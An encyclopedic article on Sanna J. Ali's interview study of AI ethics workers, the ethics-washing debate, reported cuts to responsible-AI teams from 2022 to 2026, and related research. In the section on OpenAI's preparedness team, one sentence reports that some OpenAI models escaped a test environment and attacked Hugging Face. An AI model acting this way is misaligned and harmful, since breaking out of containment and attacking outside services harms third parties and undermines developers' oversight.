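# Sanna J. Ali's study of AI ethics workers, ethics washing and the cuts to responsible-AI teams

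## The charge of ethics washing and Ali's interview study

From about 2018, large technology companies published principles for the ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and hired ethics workers to apply them to their products. These workers try to bring concerns such as fairness and privacy into product development. Many work in a responsible-AI team, which is responsible for the fairness, accountability or social effects of a company's AI. The team's official name varies, and some ethics workers belong to departments called Trust and Safety.

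Sanna J. Ali had just finished a doctorate in communication at Stanford University when she and three co-authors published *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), an interview study of ethics workers. They found that these workers were backed by company principles but had little authority, time or protection. Critics had by then argued for five years that the principles and the teams were largely for show, but few researchers had asked the people inside the companies.

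### The charge

Statements of AI principles multiplied quickly. Ben Green, who edited the special journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), cites an analysis of 36 prominent ones, of which two dated from 2014 and sixteen from 2018. Google, Microsoft and IBM published principles, and several companies added ethics teams or advisory boards. They were responding to the "techlash", a turn in public opinion against the industry after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of Facebook users' data for political advertising.

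Ethics washing is the practice of inventing or exaggerating a company's concern for ethics to gain trust or avoid regulation. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), by the technology policy scholar Ben Wagner, was an early statement of the charge. It credited the term to a talk by Chris Marsden in May of that year and argued that "ethics" had become the new name for industry self-regulation. One of Wagner's examples was a conference panel at which a member of the ethics team at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind stressed how ethically the company behaved but disclaimed responsibility for a scandal over the health data of 1.6 million people, which had been shared without a legal basis. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, made the same accusation, telling university leaders that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates in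 order to delay, postpone, avoid" regulation, according to Times Higher Education.

The best-known philosophical treatment of the charge is *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, by the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020). Bietti accepted that companies were using the word "ethics" to give a shallow appearance of good conduct, but thought that many critics had slid into "ethics bashing" by reducing moral philosophy itself to the boards and codes that companies had set up in its name. The longer version of the paper, in *Technology Ethics in Action*, lists practices that count as ethics washing, including hiring in-house philosophers who have little power to shape company policy.

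That item lets a researcher check the charge, at least in part, by asking the people whom companies hired how much power they have. What their answers would prove depends on how ethics washing is defined. Wagner and Metzinger centre their definitions on a motive, the wish to keep regulators away. The journalist Khari Johnson, whose definition Ali and her co-authors quote, defined it more broadly in VentureBeat's *How AI companies can avoid ethics washing* (2019), as "fabricating or exaggerating a company's interest in equitable AI systems", and added that it does not always begin in bad faith. Johnson also quoted Hilary Mason, then head of machine learning at the software company Cloudera, who had said at a conference that companies often realise their reputation is at risk, try to do as little as possible about it and do not think the matter through.

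The term "ethics washing" has remained in use since the controversies that produced it. Harcourt (2026) writes in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that most people now know it. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of the AI company OpenAI, uses it for cases where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint".

### How the authors gathered their evidence

Ali did all 25 interviews herself over video, and each lasted 30 to 70 minutes. Twenty-one interviewees worked or had worked on responsible AI. The other four worked in machine learning without an ethics role, and the authors included them to learn how ethics workers are seen by the colleagues they must deal with. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, the authors' policy brief of December 2023, describes all 25 as AI ethics practitioners, though the four machine learning workers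 were not. The employers were technology and consulting firms with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand staff. All but one of the interviewees had a graduate degree, 60% identified as men and about half as white.

The authors drew up a list of 85 professionals to interview, then widened it through referrals and LinkedIn's recommendations until they had contacted more than 150. Many declined, some citing non-disclosure agreements and others the advice of company lawyers or worries about privacy. Four of those who agreed would not let Ali record them. The authors also spent about 40 hours in 2022 at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics, where they could learn about the field but not observe a product team at work.

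Three of the four authors were at Stanford, and the fourth, Andrew Smart, worked at Google Research. Ali had held user research jobs at Meta, Amazon and Pinterest before the doctorate, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. These industry ties do not discredit the work, and may well have helped the authors ask better questions. But the paper disguises the names of interviewees and employers, so readers cannot tell whether any of the complaints concern a company where one of the authors has worked.

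A sample of this kind can show that a problem exists and how it comes about, but not how common it is. The authors seldom report how many interviewees made a given point, and write "many" or "multiple participants" instead. Selection could have biased the results either way, since non-disclosure agreements may have kept the people with the worst stories from talking, while people with a grievance may have been quicker to accept an interview. Ali also told participants that the study was about barriers and challenges, which invited them to talk about those. Anonymity probably made some of the interviews possible, but it also means that no outsider can compare an account with the employer's version or find out whether five similar complaints came from five companies or from one. However, Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) notes that many of the 21 ethics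 workers had worked at more than one company, so a single bad employer is unlikely to explain everything they described.

### Decoupling, and the job it creates

Ali and colleagues used neo-institutional theory, a branch of the sociology of organizations, to explain what they heard. It starts from the idea that organizations under outside pressure adopt formal structures that make them look legitimate, while daily work goes on much as before. The resulting gap is called decoupling. In their example of a gap between policy and practice, a school principal introduces a formal policy to improve teaching but is rarely in the classroom, so teachers may or may not follow it. Decoupling can also occur between practice and outcome. In that case, teachers follow the policy, but the school plays down its measures of achievement, so nobody learns whether pupils are better off.

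Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, two organizational theorists, argued in 2012 that the gap between practice and outcome had become more common than the gap between policy and practice, because an organization that openly ignores its own policy looks dishonest. They expected gaps between practice and outcome where results are hard to measure, where insiders champion a cause that came from outside, and where the organization answers to conflicting sets of demands. AI ethics fits all of these conditions, and Ali and colleagues call it a good candidate. But their evidence mostly concerns the gap between policy and practice. Interviewees described reviews that never took place and recommendations that product teams didn't carry out. Ali and colleagues had no data on whether products became fairer when a team did follow the advice.

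Ali and her co-authors use the term "ethics entrepreneur" for an ethics worker who has to bring about change by persuasion because the job carries no authority. They adapted it from "institutional entrepreneur", a term in institutional theory for people who try to establish new practices inside an existing order. Later research, such as *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), also uses "ethics entrepreneur".

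Ethics workers more often lacked support from above than met open hostility. Kate, a doctoral student who had held ethics roles at several companies (all the names are pseudonyms), found that everyone she approached said they were happy to help. But Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if that meant getting in the way of somebody's launch. The workers therefore relied on tact. Ayesha, another doctoral student with experience at several companies, said she was supposed to message engineers but could not message them too much. Dave, who worked in Trust and Safety, would find out who had the most influence on a team and make sure that the right people were in the room when he presented results.

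### Launches come first

Product managers decide how a team spends its time and money, and they work to a launch deadline. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, met no antagonism to her suggestions, but teams told her they had no time and had to get to launch. Interviewees said that leadership set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind. Ethics work needs some of that money to collect or relabel a dataset, or some of that time to test whether a model treats groups of people differently. If nobody had budgeted for it, the ethics worker had to ask the product team to pay for it from its own project funds.

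This was worse because teams often called in the ethics worker after they had trained the model and shortly before release, when any serious change had to be rushed. Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought most of the resulting anger would disappear if the conversation began early, and wondered why projects came to ethics review so late. Ali told Stanford HAI that a product could also ship without ethics input because the product team did not want to work with the ethics team, which could not insist on a review, or because a manager turned down a request to delay.

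Some ethics workers adapted by changing their vocabulary. Kate very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team and instead offered to help it make a better product. The tactic is sensible, and the authors treat it that way, but it works only where the ethical fix also improves the product. It doesn't help in a case several interviewees raised, where the right answer was not to use AI for the feature at all.

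One interviewee, Siva, was a director at a large technology company and had no ethics role. He had never consulted the company's fairness team and did not see how a small team could audit every product. He said he had never noticed an ethical problem near or after a launch, because the company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

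The authors also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms whether they had heard of a responsible-AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six replied, and one had. The authors take this as a hint that ethics workers are even more isolated than the interviews suggest, and leave the question to later research. The result matters because ethics workers depend on product managers' cooperation to do their job. But it can hardly be more than a hint, since all six replies came from acquaintances and the authors don't say whether all six companies had such a team.

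### Ethics in a company run on metrics

Companies set a common goal with a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users, then give teams smaller targets under it and promote people for meeting them. A fairness fix that slows a launch or lowers engagement therefore sets back the product team in ways it can measure, while the benefit is usually hard to measure. Dave said that quarterly goals would get in the way however much people wanted to do a good job. Early on, someone had told him that if he could ever get the chief executive to make ethics a North Star metric, it would change everything.

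James's internship shows what happens when ethics workers accept these terms. The company's business depended on engagement, or how much people used its platform. His team had to find evidence of real-world harm from the platform strong enough to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by throttling it. James compared this to predicting the future and saw no such evidence while he was there. Meanwhile, features that raised engagement kept their priority.

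That burden of proof was lopsided. Product teams often assumed, without having to prove it, that a fairness intervention would make their models less accurate. Ethics workers had to justify the intervention and calm that fear in advance, although Dave had not found that accuracy fell in practice. When ethics workers offered software for comparing a model's performance across demographic groups, engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. There was often no answer in the law or the research. The engineers' question was fair, and it would be hard to answer even in a company with the best intentions, because someone still has to decide how much inequality between groups is acceptable.

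### Reorganizations

Ethics workers who rely on persuasion need to know their colleagues, but technology companies constantly move people around. Ali and her coauthors trace these moves to Agile, a style of software development built on small tasks, fast releases and frequent changes of direction. James thought managers had come to treat the organization chart like a website, repeatedly testing small changes to see what improved the numbers. His team had three bosses in three months, and he could not find out which projects others had already tried.

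This barrier has the least support of the three. Multiple participants mentioned reorganizations, but the authors describe only one case in detail, that of an intern on a short stay whose main complaint was lost knowledge. The claim that reorganizations also break the relationships ethics entrepreneurs depend on is plausible, but it is largely the authors' inference. Reorganizations also differ from the outright cuts to responsible-AI teams that the press reported from 2022 on, which removed the ethics workers themselves.

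### Who carries the risk

Under these conditions, a company can have an ethics policy but no procedure that stops a product, so a person has to speak up to stop it. The authors call this the individualization of risk, because the career and personal risks of raising an ethical problem shift from the company to the worker who raises it. Sam said that "being very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky because the process had no place for it, and she had to appeal to leadership.

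Dave's story is the clearest. He had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer and realized that if a launch had a serious problem, he would be the one to find it and would in effect have to be the whistleblower. He had no protection, nobody acknowledged the stress, and people in his position were often too junior to be making such decisions, so he left. If the company had had a formal review with the power to delay a release, a committee would have reported any such problem instead of him.

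Ali and colleagues argue that the burden falls hardest on workers from marginalized groups. They say that people who have experienced discrimination are more likely to see the work as a vocation, and so to feel that they must speak up. Ayesha, a Black woman, said that the work "hits differently" and that she often felt obliged to object to things well beyond her own team. Such workers may also face worse consequences for speaking up. Ayesha described an engineering culture in which it was acceptable to tear people down, and some of the pushback she received in professional settings reminded her of white supremacist threads online. She said she could not shut it down and had to stay gracious. Ali and colleagues report that many participants thought marginalized colleagues were more exposed, though Dave, a white man, also felt enough pressure to quit. Most of the first-hand detail comes from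 Ayesha, and the sample is too small to compare groups.

Many interviewees cited the case of Timnit Gebru, a Black woman who co-led Google's ethical AI team. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports that she announced on 2 December 2020 that the company had forced her out. According to Fortune (2020), Gebru said that Google had fired her, while Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign and that Google had accepted. Both agree that her departure followed Google's request that she withdraw a paper she had co-written, which discussed racial bias in large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, adds that Google faulted the paper for ignoring recent technical advances, and that the company also fired Meg Mitchell, the team's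 other leader.

The case helps explain the interviewees' behaviour. If the co-lead of one of the industry's best-known ethics teams could lose her post in a dispute over a research paper, a junior colleague had reason to hesitate before trying to delay a launch. But one famous case, which the interviewees knew from the news, is weak evidence about risk in general.

### Why the authors think "ethics washing" is too simple

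Ali and colleagues call the charge overly simplistic because ethics interventions do sometimes succeed. Interviewees described deeply curious and sympathetic colleagues, and early consultations that shaped a product's direction. A small minority worked at companies that had begun to require an impact assessment at the start of development, with a committee to approve sensitive uses. Ayesha observed that leadership must have wanted the team to some extent, or it would never have formed. None of this would be expected if the jobs were only for show. But success depended on who happened to be on the product team and how well the ethics worker got on with them, so the same problem might be fixed in one product and ignored in another. For that reason, Ali and colleagues also reject the companies' picture of structural reform.

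The argument works against the crudest version of the charge, which says that ethics workers are just for show and nothing they do matters. Even there the evidence is limited, because the interviewees describe tactics that worked for them, but the authors do not follow any product through to show what changed. The argument is much weaker against Johnson's version, which depends only on whether a company exaggerates its concern for ethics. A company that advertises its principles while its ethics workers plead for a few hours of an engineer's time is exaggerating, whatever those workers achieve.

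Motive mattered most to Wagner and Metzinger. Decoupling can happen without a cynical plan, since a company can mean what it says and still reward only launches, but there may also be such a plan. Ali and colleagues suggest that the lack of authority may reflect "the intended symbolic nature of the role". Ethics workers are poorly placed to settle this, because they see what leadership gives them but have to guess why. The executives who founded the teams would know more, but the most senior person whose rank the study gives is Siva, who had never needed to consult an ethics team.

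## Reports of cuts to responsible-AI teams, 2022 to 2026

From September 2022 the press reported cuts to responsible-AI teams at Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and Twitch, and in 2026 a second set of reports concerned OpenAI and Google. Some companies dismissed people, while others moved them to new departments. Several have had to explain the cuts, although executives have rarely said in public why they founded the teams. The teams in the earlier reports worked on fairness and social effects, whereas those in the 2026 reports worked largely on safety, which at these companies means preventing disasters such as an AI model helping someone to build a biological weapon.

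### Meta, Twitter and Twitch

In March 2023, the Financial Times added up the first cuts. They affected dozens of ethics workers, out of tens of thousands of people the companies had laid off, according to Information Age's summary of the count, *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*.

Meta disbanded its responsible innovation team in September 2022. The team had about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers, whose work included assessing the effects of Facebook and Instagram on civil rights. Meta told Bove that most of them were still at the company and now worked directly with product teams (*Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, 2023).

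Twitter dismissed its machine-learning ethics team in early November 2022, days after Elon Musk took over. The team worked to make Twitter's algorithms fairer and more transparent, and had run a "bias bounty" that paid outsiders for finding bias in them. A news story carried by the site Prasashan in March 2023 says that all but one of the team's 18 members lost their jobs, including its head, Rumman Chowdhury. Bove, citing Wired, writes that the team knew Musk meant to eliminate it and rushed to release months of research before he arrived. Twitter, which by then had no working press office, gave no explanation.

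Twitch, a live-streaming service owned by Amazon, dismissed the "handful" of people in its responsible-AI team in March 2023, when it cut about 400 of its 2,500 staff. It also moved others who had worked on responsible AI to different topics. The team's product manager had earlier told streamers at the company's conference that Twitch was "committed to being a leader" in fair recommendations, and had asked them to fill in demographic surveys so the team could look for discrimination. A spokesperson referred Prasashan's reporters to a blog post in which the chief executive blamed the economy for the layoffs.

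Other cuts are harder to confirm. A source told the Financial Times that ethics staff were among the 12,000 people Google had laid off, but Google gave no number, and a spokesperson told Bove that the newspaper's claims were "inaccurate". A former Snap employee said that layoffs in summer 2022 included one of the few people working full time on fairness in machine learning and derailed a new working group on the subject. Snap replied that it had no dedicated AI ethics team but still employed people to develop products responsibly.

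Meta also had a separate Responsible AI team, and accounts of its end differ. Bove reports that Meta began to decentralize the team in 2022 and moved its members closer to the product groups. 波波夫 (2026), in *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了*, a commentary from the research institute of the Chinese technology company Tencent, says that Meta broke the team up in 2023 and that ethics review became a rubber stamp. These accounts could both be true if Meta broke up the team in stages. But the commentary also says that the break-up drove Meta's chief ethicist, Chloé Bakalar, to OpenAI, and Ramesh (2026), in *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure*, reports that Bakalar did not move there until August 2025. Because of that gap of nearly two years, the commentary is weak evidence of Meta's motives and not strong evidence of the date.

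### Microsoft's ethics and society team

The Microsoft case is the best documented, because the newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of an executive explaining the decision to the team. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the ethics and society team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. The team helped product designers apply the company's rules and principles, which another group, the Office of Responsible AI, wrote. A former member recalled that people would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do. By 2022 it was studying the risks of building OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products.

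A reorganization in October 2022 left the team with about seven people. John Montgomery, the corporate vice-president for AI, told the team that the pressure from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was "very very high" to take OpenAI's newest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". Because of this, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the company. One employee asked him to reconsider, citing the team's concern about the company's effects on society. Montgomery declined but said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, and that more of the work would be done inside product teams. Those who stayed found they were too few to carry out their plans. On March 6, 2023, Montgomery called them to an online meeting, where they learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

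Some reports, including those of Information Age and Prasashan, say the team ended in January 2023, probably because Microsoft's round of 10,000 layoffs dates from that month. Platformer counts the team among those layoffs, although the team's last members did not find out until March. March 6 is therefore the better date for the team's end.

The team shrank from 30 people to none mostly through transfers. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, said fewer than ten people lost their jobs and some former members had joined the company's other responsible-AI groups. Platformer doesn't give the team's size just before the October reorganization, so the number who moved then is unknown.

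The company said that it had increased the number of people accountable for its AI principles over the previous six years, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. Shaw put the number working on such issues at "hundreds". That may well be right, but it doesn't show how much of their time those people spend on ethics or whether they can delay a product. It also doesn't answer the employees' main complaint that nobody now had the specific job of turning the principles into design decisions.

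In 2022, before the cut, the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which generates pictures from written prompts. Testing had shown that a prompt with an artist's name and a medium could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. The team warned that this could harm Microsoft's brand as well as artists, much as Ali's interviewees presented fairness as a way to make a better product. It proposed blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the memo. Both accounts could be true, since the company could have made other changes, but in either case the team could only recommend changes.

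### OpenAI and Google in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team, whose job was to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in July, less than a year after joining. Citing the Financial Times, Ramesh reports that Bakalar was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that it had no plans for a direct replacement. A spokesperson said that AI ethics did not belong to one person or team and that several research teams took it into account. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) describes the departure as one of several high-profile exits in the same few weeks. Neither Bakalar nor OpenAI has made the reasons for it public.

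OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, is a disputed case and concerns safety rather than ethics. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI closed the team in late July, weeks after some of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated that account and then added OpenAI's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The dispute is largely about what counts as disbanding. Both sides agree that senior staff in different teams now handle subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity, and OpenAI adds that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but that no single team now had a complete overview.

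In August 2026 Google prepared to transfer about 90 people from its AI laboratory, DeepMind, to its global affairs department, which handles lobbying and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* calls the group Google's AI responsibility team. The team works on both safety and ethics, testing whether models can help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and studying the psychological effects of chatbots. Some members feared losing independence and access to DeepMind's developers. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that they also feared becoming less able to spot risks in new models. According to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, Helen King, the DeepMind vice-president who leads the team, said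 that its remit, headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind would not change. Google said that bringing its safety and responsibility teams together would give them more influence over its models and products.

Two years earlier, in April 2024, Google had announced a move in the opposite direction. It said in *Building for our AI future* that responsible-AI teams in its research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". These may not have been the same people as in 2026. But if closeness to the models was a good reason to move staff into DeepMind, that reasoning also supports the worries of staff about moving out.

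### How the cuts became linked to Ali's study

Ali and her co-authors do not discuss the cuts in their paper. Nor do Stanford HAI's June 2023 article, the policy brief that followed in December, or Al Jazeera's report on the brief. Most of the press coverage of the 2022 and 2023 cuts came out before the study and so could not have used it. Later works, such as *Minimum Viable Ethics*, mention both the study and the cuts.

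The study describes teams with little authority, and the news reports describe companies cutting such teams with little difficulty. But because the study disguises employers, outsiders can't tell whether any interviewee belonged to a team that a company later cut.

### Why companies cut the teams

In Prasashan's story, Timnit Gebru, whom the interviewees often mentioned, explained the cuts as ethics washing. She had come to see companies' internal ethics efforts as "window dressing" that they cast aside when it becomes inconvenient or they need to save money. Twitch fits this description because it advertised its commitment to fairness and then dismissed the people who were supposed to deliver it. However, a company that wanted only the reputation had a reason to keep its team, because a handful of salaries is cheap publicity and abolishing the team brought bad press. Triveni Gandhi, who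 leads responsible AI at the software company Dataiku, told VentureBeat that her clients reacted to Twitter's cuts by resolving to do better. The cuts are decent evidence that companies had exaggerated how much they valued the teams, which is enough for Khari Johnson's broad definition of ethics washing. But they don't show much about why the companies founded the teams years earlier, often under different managers and, at Twitter, a different owner.

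Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI say instead that the work now takes place inside product or research teams. This is at least partly true, since Meta and Microsoft did move most of the staff. The change could even be an improvement, because Ali's interviewees complained that product teams called them in too late, and an ethics worker who sits with the engineers would be there from the start. Chowdhury also saw possible benefits if the companies were serious about it. But an ethics worker inside a product team may end up answering to the manager whose launch they want to delay, with no separate team to back them. Nobody seems to have followed the transferred staff to find out how much ethics work they still do. The explanation also doesn't apply to Twitter, which dismissed nearly everyone, or Twitch, which took its remaining people off responsible AI.

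Cost-cutting as an explanation has better support in the 2022 and 2023 cases. Zvika Krieger, the former head of Meta's responsible innovation team, told Vanham, Meyer and Murray (2022), in *After Facebook and Twitter layoffs, dozens of companies*, that "once the belt gets tightened" such teams face a higher bar for showing their impact. Chowdhury said that companies see AI ethics as "a cost center, not a revenue center". The venture capitalist Hemant Taneja saw a more basic problem. He told Vanham and colleagues that Meta had lacked the right governance and business model early on, so its responsible innovation efforts were only ever reactive.

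The reported cases are only limited evidence that ethics teams fared worse than their colleagues. Twitch cut 16% of its staff but its whole responsible-AI team, and Twitter cut about half of its staff in the first round but 17 of the 18 people in its ethics team. However, companies often cut whole teams at a time. Meta's layoffs of November 2022, for example, eliminated Probability, a respected 50-person machine-learning research group with no ethics role. Journalists also had much more reason to report on ethics teams that disappeared than on those that survived, so the reported cases can't show how often companies cut ethics teams.

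Cost-cutting explains Microsoft's cuts less well. The October reorganization mostly moved people within the company, and Montgomery gave speed as the reason. By the time Microsoft dismissed the last seven, it had invested $11 billion in OpenAI, so their salaries were trivial by comparison. The 2026 cases don't look like cost-cutting either, because Google promised to keep the headcount and OpenAI's reported changes to the preparedness team are not known to have eliminated any jobs.

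Adam Shostack, a software security specialist formerly at Microsoft, suggested another reason in *Layoffs in Responsible AI Teams*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He recalled that, about 20 years earlier, a Microsoft colleague had explained that the company did not require code reviews because they did not scale. Software developers work through defined tasks, such as bugs and tickets, and a request to "stop and reflect" is not one. Shostack offered this as a guess, and he focused more on giving developers something to act on than on the limits of a central team. His explanation fits the requests for a target score from engineers in Ali's study, and Siva's doubts about what a small team could audit.

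But the Microsoft team is an awkward example for Shostack, who quotes the remark "I don't know how this applies" to show the value of actionable advice. Platformer reports that the remark was about the principles of the Office of Responsible AI, and that the ethics and society team existed to solve this problem. Microsoft cut the team and kept the office. The memo on Bing Image Creator had also given the developers a well-defined task, blocking the names of living artists, but the employees said the developers did not do it.

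### Competition and "ethics suppression"

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026), a comparison of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, focuses on pressure to ship quickly, the reason Montgomery gave. Victor Frimpong, of SBS Swiss Business School, defines ethics suppression as ethical oversight that formally exists but has little practical effect on decisions. Unlike ethics washing, which concerns whether a company's commitment is genuine, ethics suppression concerns whether its ethics staff have authority, so it can occur even at a sincere company. Frimpong argues that competition causes ethics suppression by shortening the time for review, weakening ethics workers' power to challenge decisions and scattering responsibility across departments.

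The idea is close to the gap between policy and practice that Ali and colleagues describe, and Frimpong acknowledges drawing on earlier work on decoupling. The idea adds change over time. An ethics team can have real influence in a quiet year and lose it when a rival launches a product, even though the company's principles haven't changed.

The study is a weak test of that idea. Frimpong acknowledges working alone from public documents, without interviews or internal records. All four companies were under strong competitive pressure and had already had a public controversy, which was a condition for including them. The study has no comparison company without that pressure, so it can't separate the effect of competition from that of size, management or bad luck. The sections on Meta and Microsoft also leave out the teams that those companies cut. Frimpong finds evidence of conflict "less visible"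 at Microsoft than at Google and OpenAI, but Platformer's recording is very direct evidence. In it, an executive tells an ethics team that it must shrink because products have to ship faster.

The race to release chatbots began after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By then Meta had disbanded its responsible innovation team and Twitter had dismissed its ethics team, so the race can't have caused either cut. It better explains the cut at Microsoft, which already had access to OpenAI's models and was in a hurry to use them.

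The barriers Ali describes fit both the speed and the cost explanations. If launches come first, a team that asks for delay is an obstacle, and if a company rewards only what it can measure, a team with no metric will struggle to meet Krieger's higher bar. The barriers also give reason to doubt that moving ethics workers into product teams is enough, because that is where the deadlines and targets are set. They support the ethics-washing explanation less, since a team without authority is easy to abolish whether or not its founders were sincere.

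Researchers can't tell from these cases which explanation is right, because the companies that cut teams were usually saving money, reorganizing and trying to ship faster in the same few months. To separate the causes, they would need to compare these companies with similar ones that kept their teams, or to see what executives wrote to one another before deciding. Even the Microsoft recording captures only what Montgomery chose to tell the affected staff, and he told them in the same meeting that the team was not going away.

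## What other studies of AI ethics workers found

Researchers had been interviewing ethics workers for several years before Ali and her co-authors did, and many more have since. They largely agree about the obstacles these workers face, but less about how far ethics work has become a normal part of building AI. Very few have measured its effect on products.

### Studies before Ali's

In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd drew on interviews with ethics workers in Silicon Valley to argue that three beliefs common in the industry limited what these workers could do: that talented people can be trusted to find the right answer themselves, that technical tools can fix social problems, and that ethics has to make commercial sense. These beliefs leave room for a fairness checklist but not for a proposal to drop a profitable product. According to a later review, Deng,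 Balayn and colleagues' *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), the study also described organizations that told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for bias, and that sometimes adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations. This is more direct evidence of the organizations' motives than Ali's interviews offer.

In 2021, Bogdana Rakova, Rumman Chowdhury (whom Twitter dismissed in 2022) and two colleagues published another interview study. They asked people working on responsible AI in industry what held them back and what would help. *Minimum Viable Ethics* summarizes the main obstacles as weak decision-making for which nobody was accountable and a haphazard choice of projects, often in reaction to events. Ali's interviewees later made much the same complaints.

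*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, surveyed people who audit algorithms for bias and other harms, some as employees and some from outside. Of these auditors, 80% said they had made recommendations that were not carried out. One ignored recommendation in a career is enough to put an auditor among the 80%, so the figure doesn't measure how many recommendations companies followed.

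### What ethics workers achieve in products

*Minimum Viable Ethics* is the closest study to Ali's in method. Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Jonathan Mayer interviewed 26 ethics workers in the United States between February and July 2023. Eighteen worked at five companies with at least 80,000 employees each, and the rest at three much smaller ones. The researchers cite Ali for the term "ethics entrepreneur" and for the decoupling of companies' principles from their products. They ask separately whether ethics workers manage to establish new procedures and whether those procedures change what companies release.

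At the companies with the most established programmes, a product team had to pass an ethics review before release, alongside reviews for privacy, accessibility and security. It also had to write documents on risks and fairness, which senior leaders appeared to read closely. Some ethics workers had built fairness measures into the software that engineers use to compare two versions of a product, so the results automatically appeared next to the business figures.

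The effect on products was much less certain. Interviewees could talk at length about finding and measuring problems, but many admitted that they didn't really know what product teams had decided to do about them. Measuring a problem requires little from a product team, while fixing it may delay a launch or remove a feature. One applied scientist, brought in three months before a major release, was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures, but these had not given its ethics workers control over the result.

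The workers did win some changes. The same scientist's team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team refused to limit a function it considered a selling point, but accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. An engineer in the study described a tool for distinguishing types of sensitive content during high-risk periods such as elections. It began as an emergency measure and grew into a broader project.

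The arguments that worked best with product teams were that a change was required by law, would improve the product, or would help the company through a public crisis. The legal argument was the strongest. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a regulatory requirement, that would override any amount of disagreement among executives. A product manager on an ethics team saw "virtually no way" to get a fairness fix done if it would clearly hurt the product and there was no legal risk in the near future.

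The study's title plays on the "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. The researchers apply their version of the term to ethics work that survives only where it serves compliance or product quality. Presenting fairness as product quality, as Ali's interviewee Kate did, makes it hard to justify work on problems that concern small groups, because product teams judge quality partly by the number of users affected. One engineer wanted to promote better local content for civic engagement, but the product team objected that working on such a small part of the platform would not help it meet its main targets.

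These findings improve on Ali's because the researchers asked about products directly. But they still rely on the accounts of people who often could not see the final decision, and there were no product records to check those accounts against. Several interviewees had lost their jobs before or after the interviews, which may have affected what they said. As a better measure, the researchers suggest that a company could count how often somebody approves an update that has failed a bias threshold.

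### Colleagues who see no ethical problem

Ali puts much of the blame on deadlines and missing authority. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, found another obstacle: many of the people building models do not think responsible AI concerns them. They do not cite Ali, so their study is separate evidence and not a test of her theory.

The researchers first sat in on about 22 hours of governance meetings, project meetings and working sessions at one technology organization in 2023, and interviewed five staff. The organization's committed governance team supplied templates, training and personal coaching. Even so, responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings that team was invited to. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately replied that the project had none. Another team filled in its assessment templates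 after the fact, solely to show clients that it had complied.

The researchers suspected that familiar news stories about race and gender bias had led data scientists to assume that other projects were safe. To test a remedy, they ran a controlled study with 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already advocates of responsible AI. Each participant looked for possible harms in their own project, first without help and then after reading stories generated by a language model. Some read plain stories, while others read "sticky" ones written to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one sticky story, maintenance software detects that hardly anyone uses a building's accessibility lift and keeps postponing its repairs, until the lift breaks down and traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

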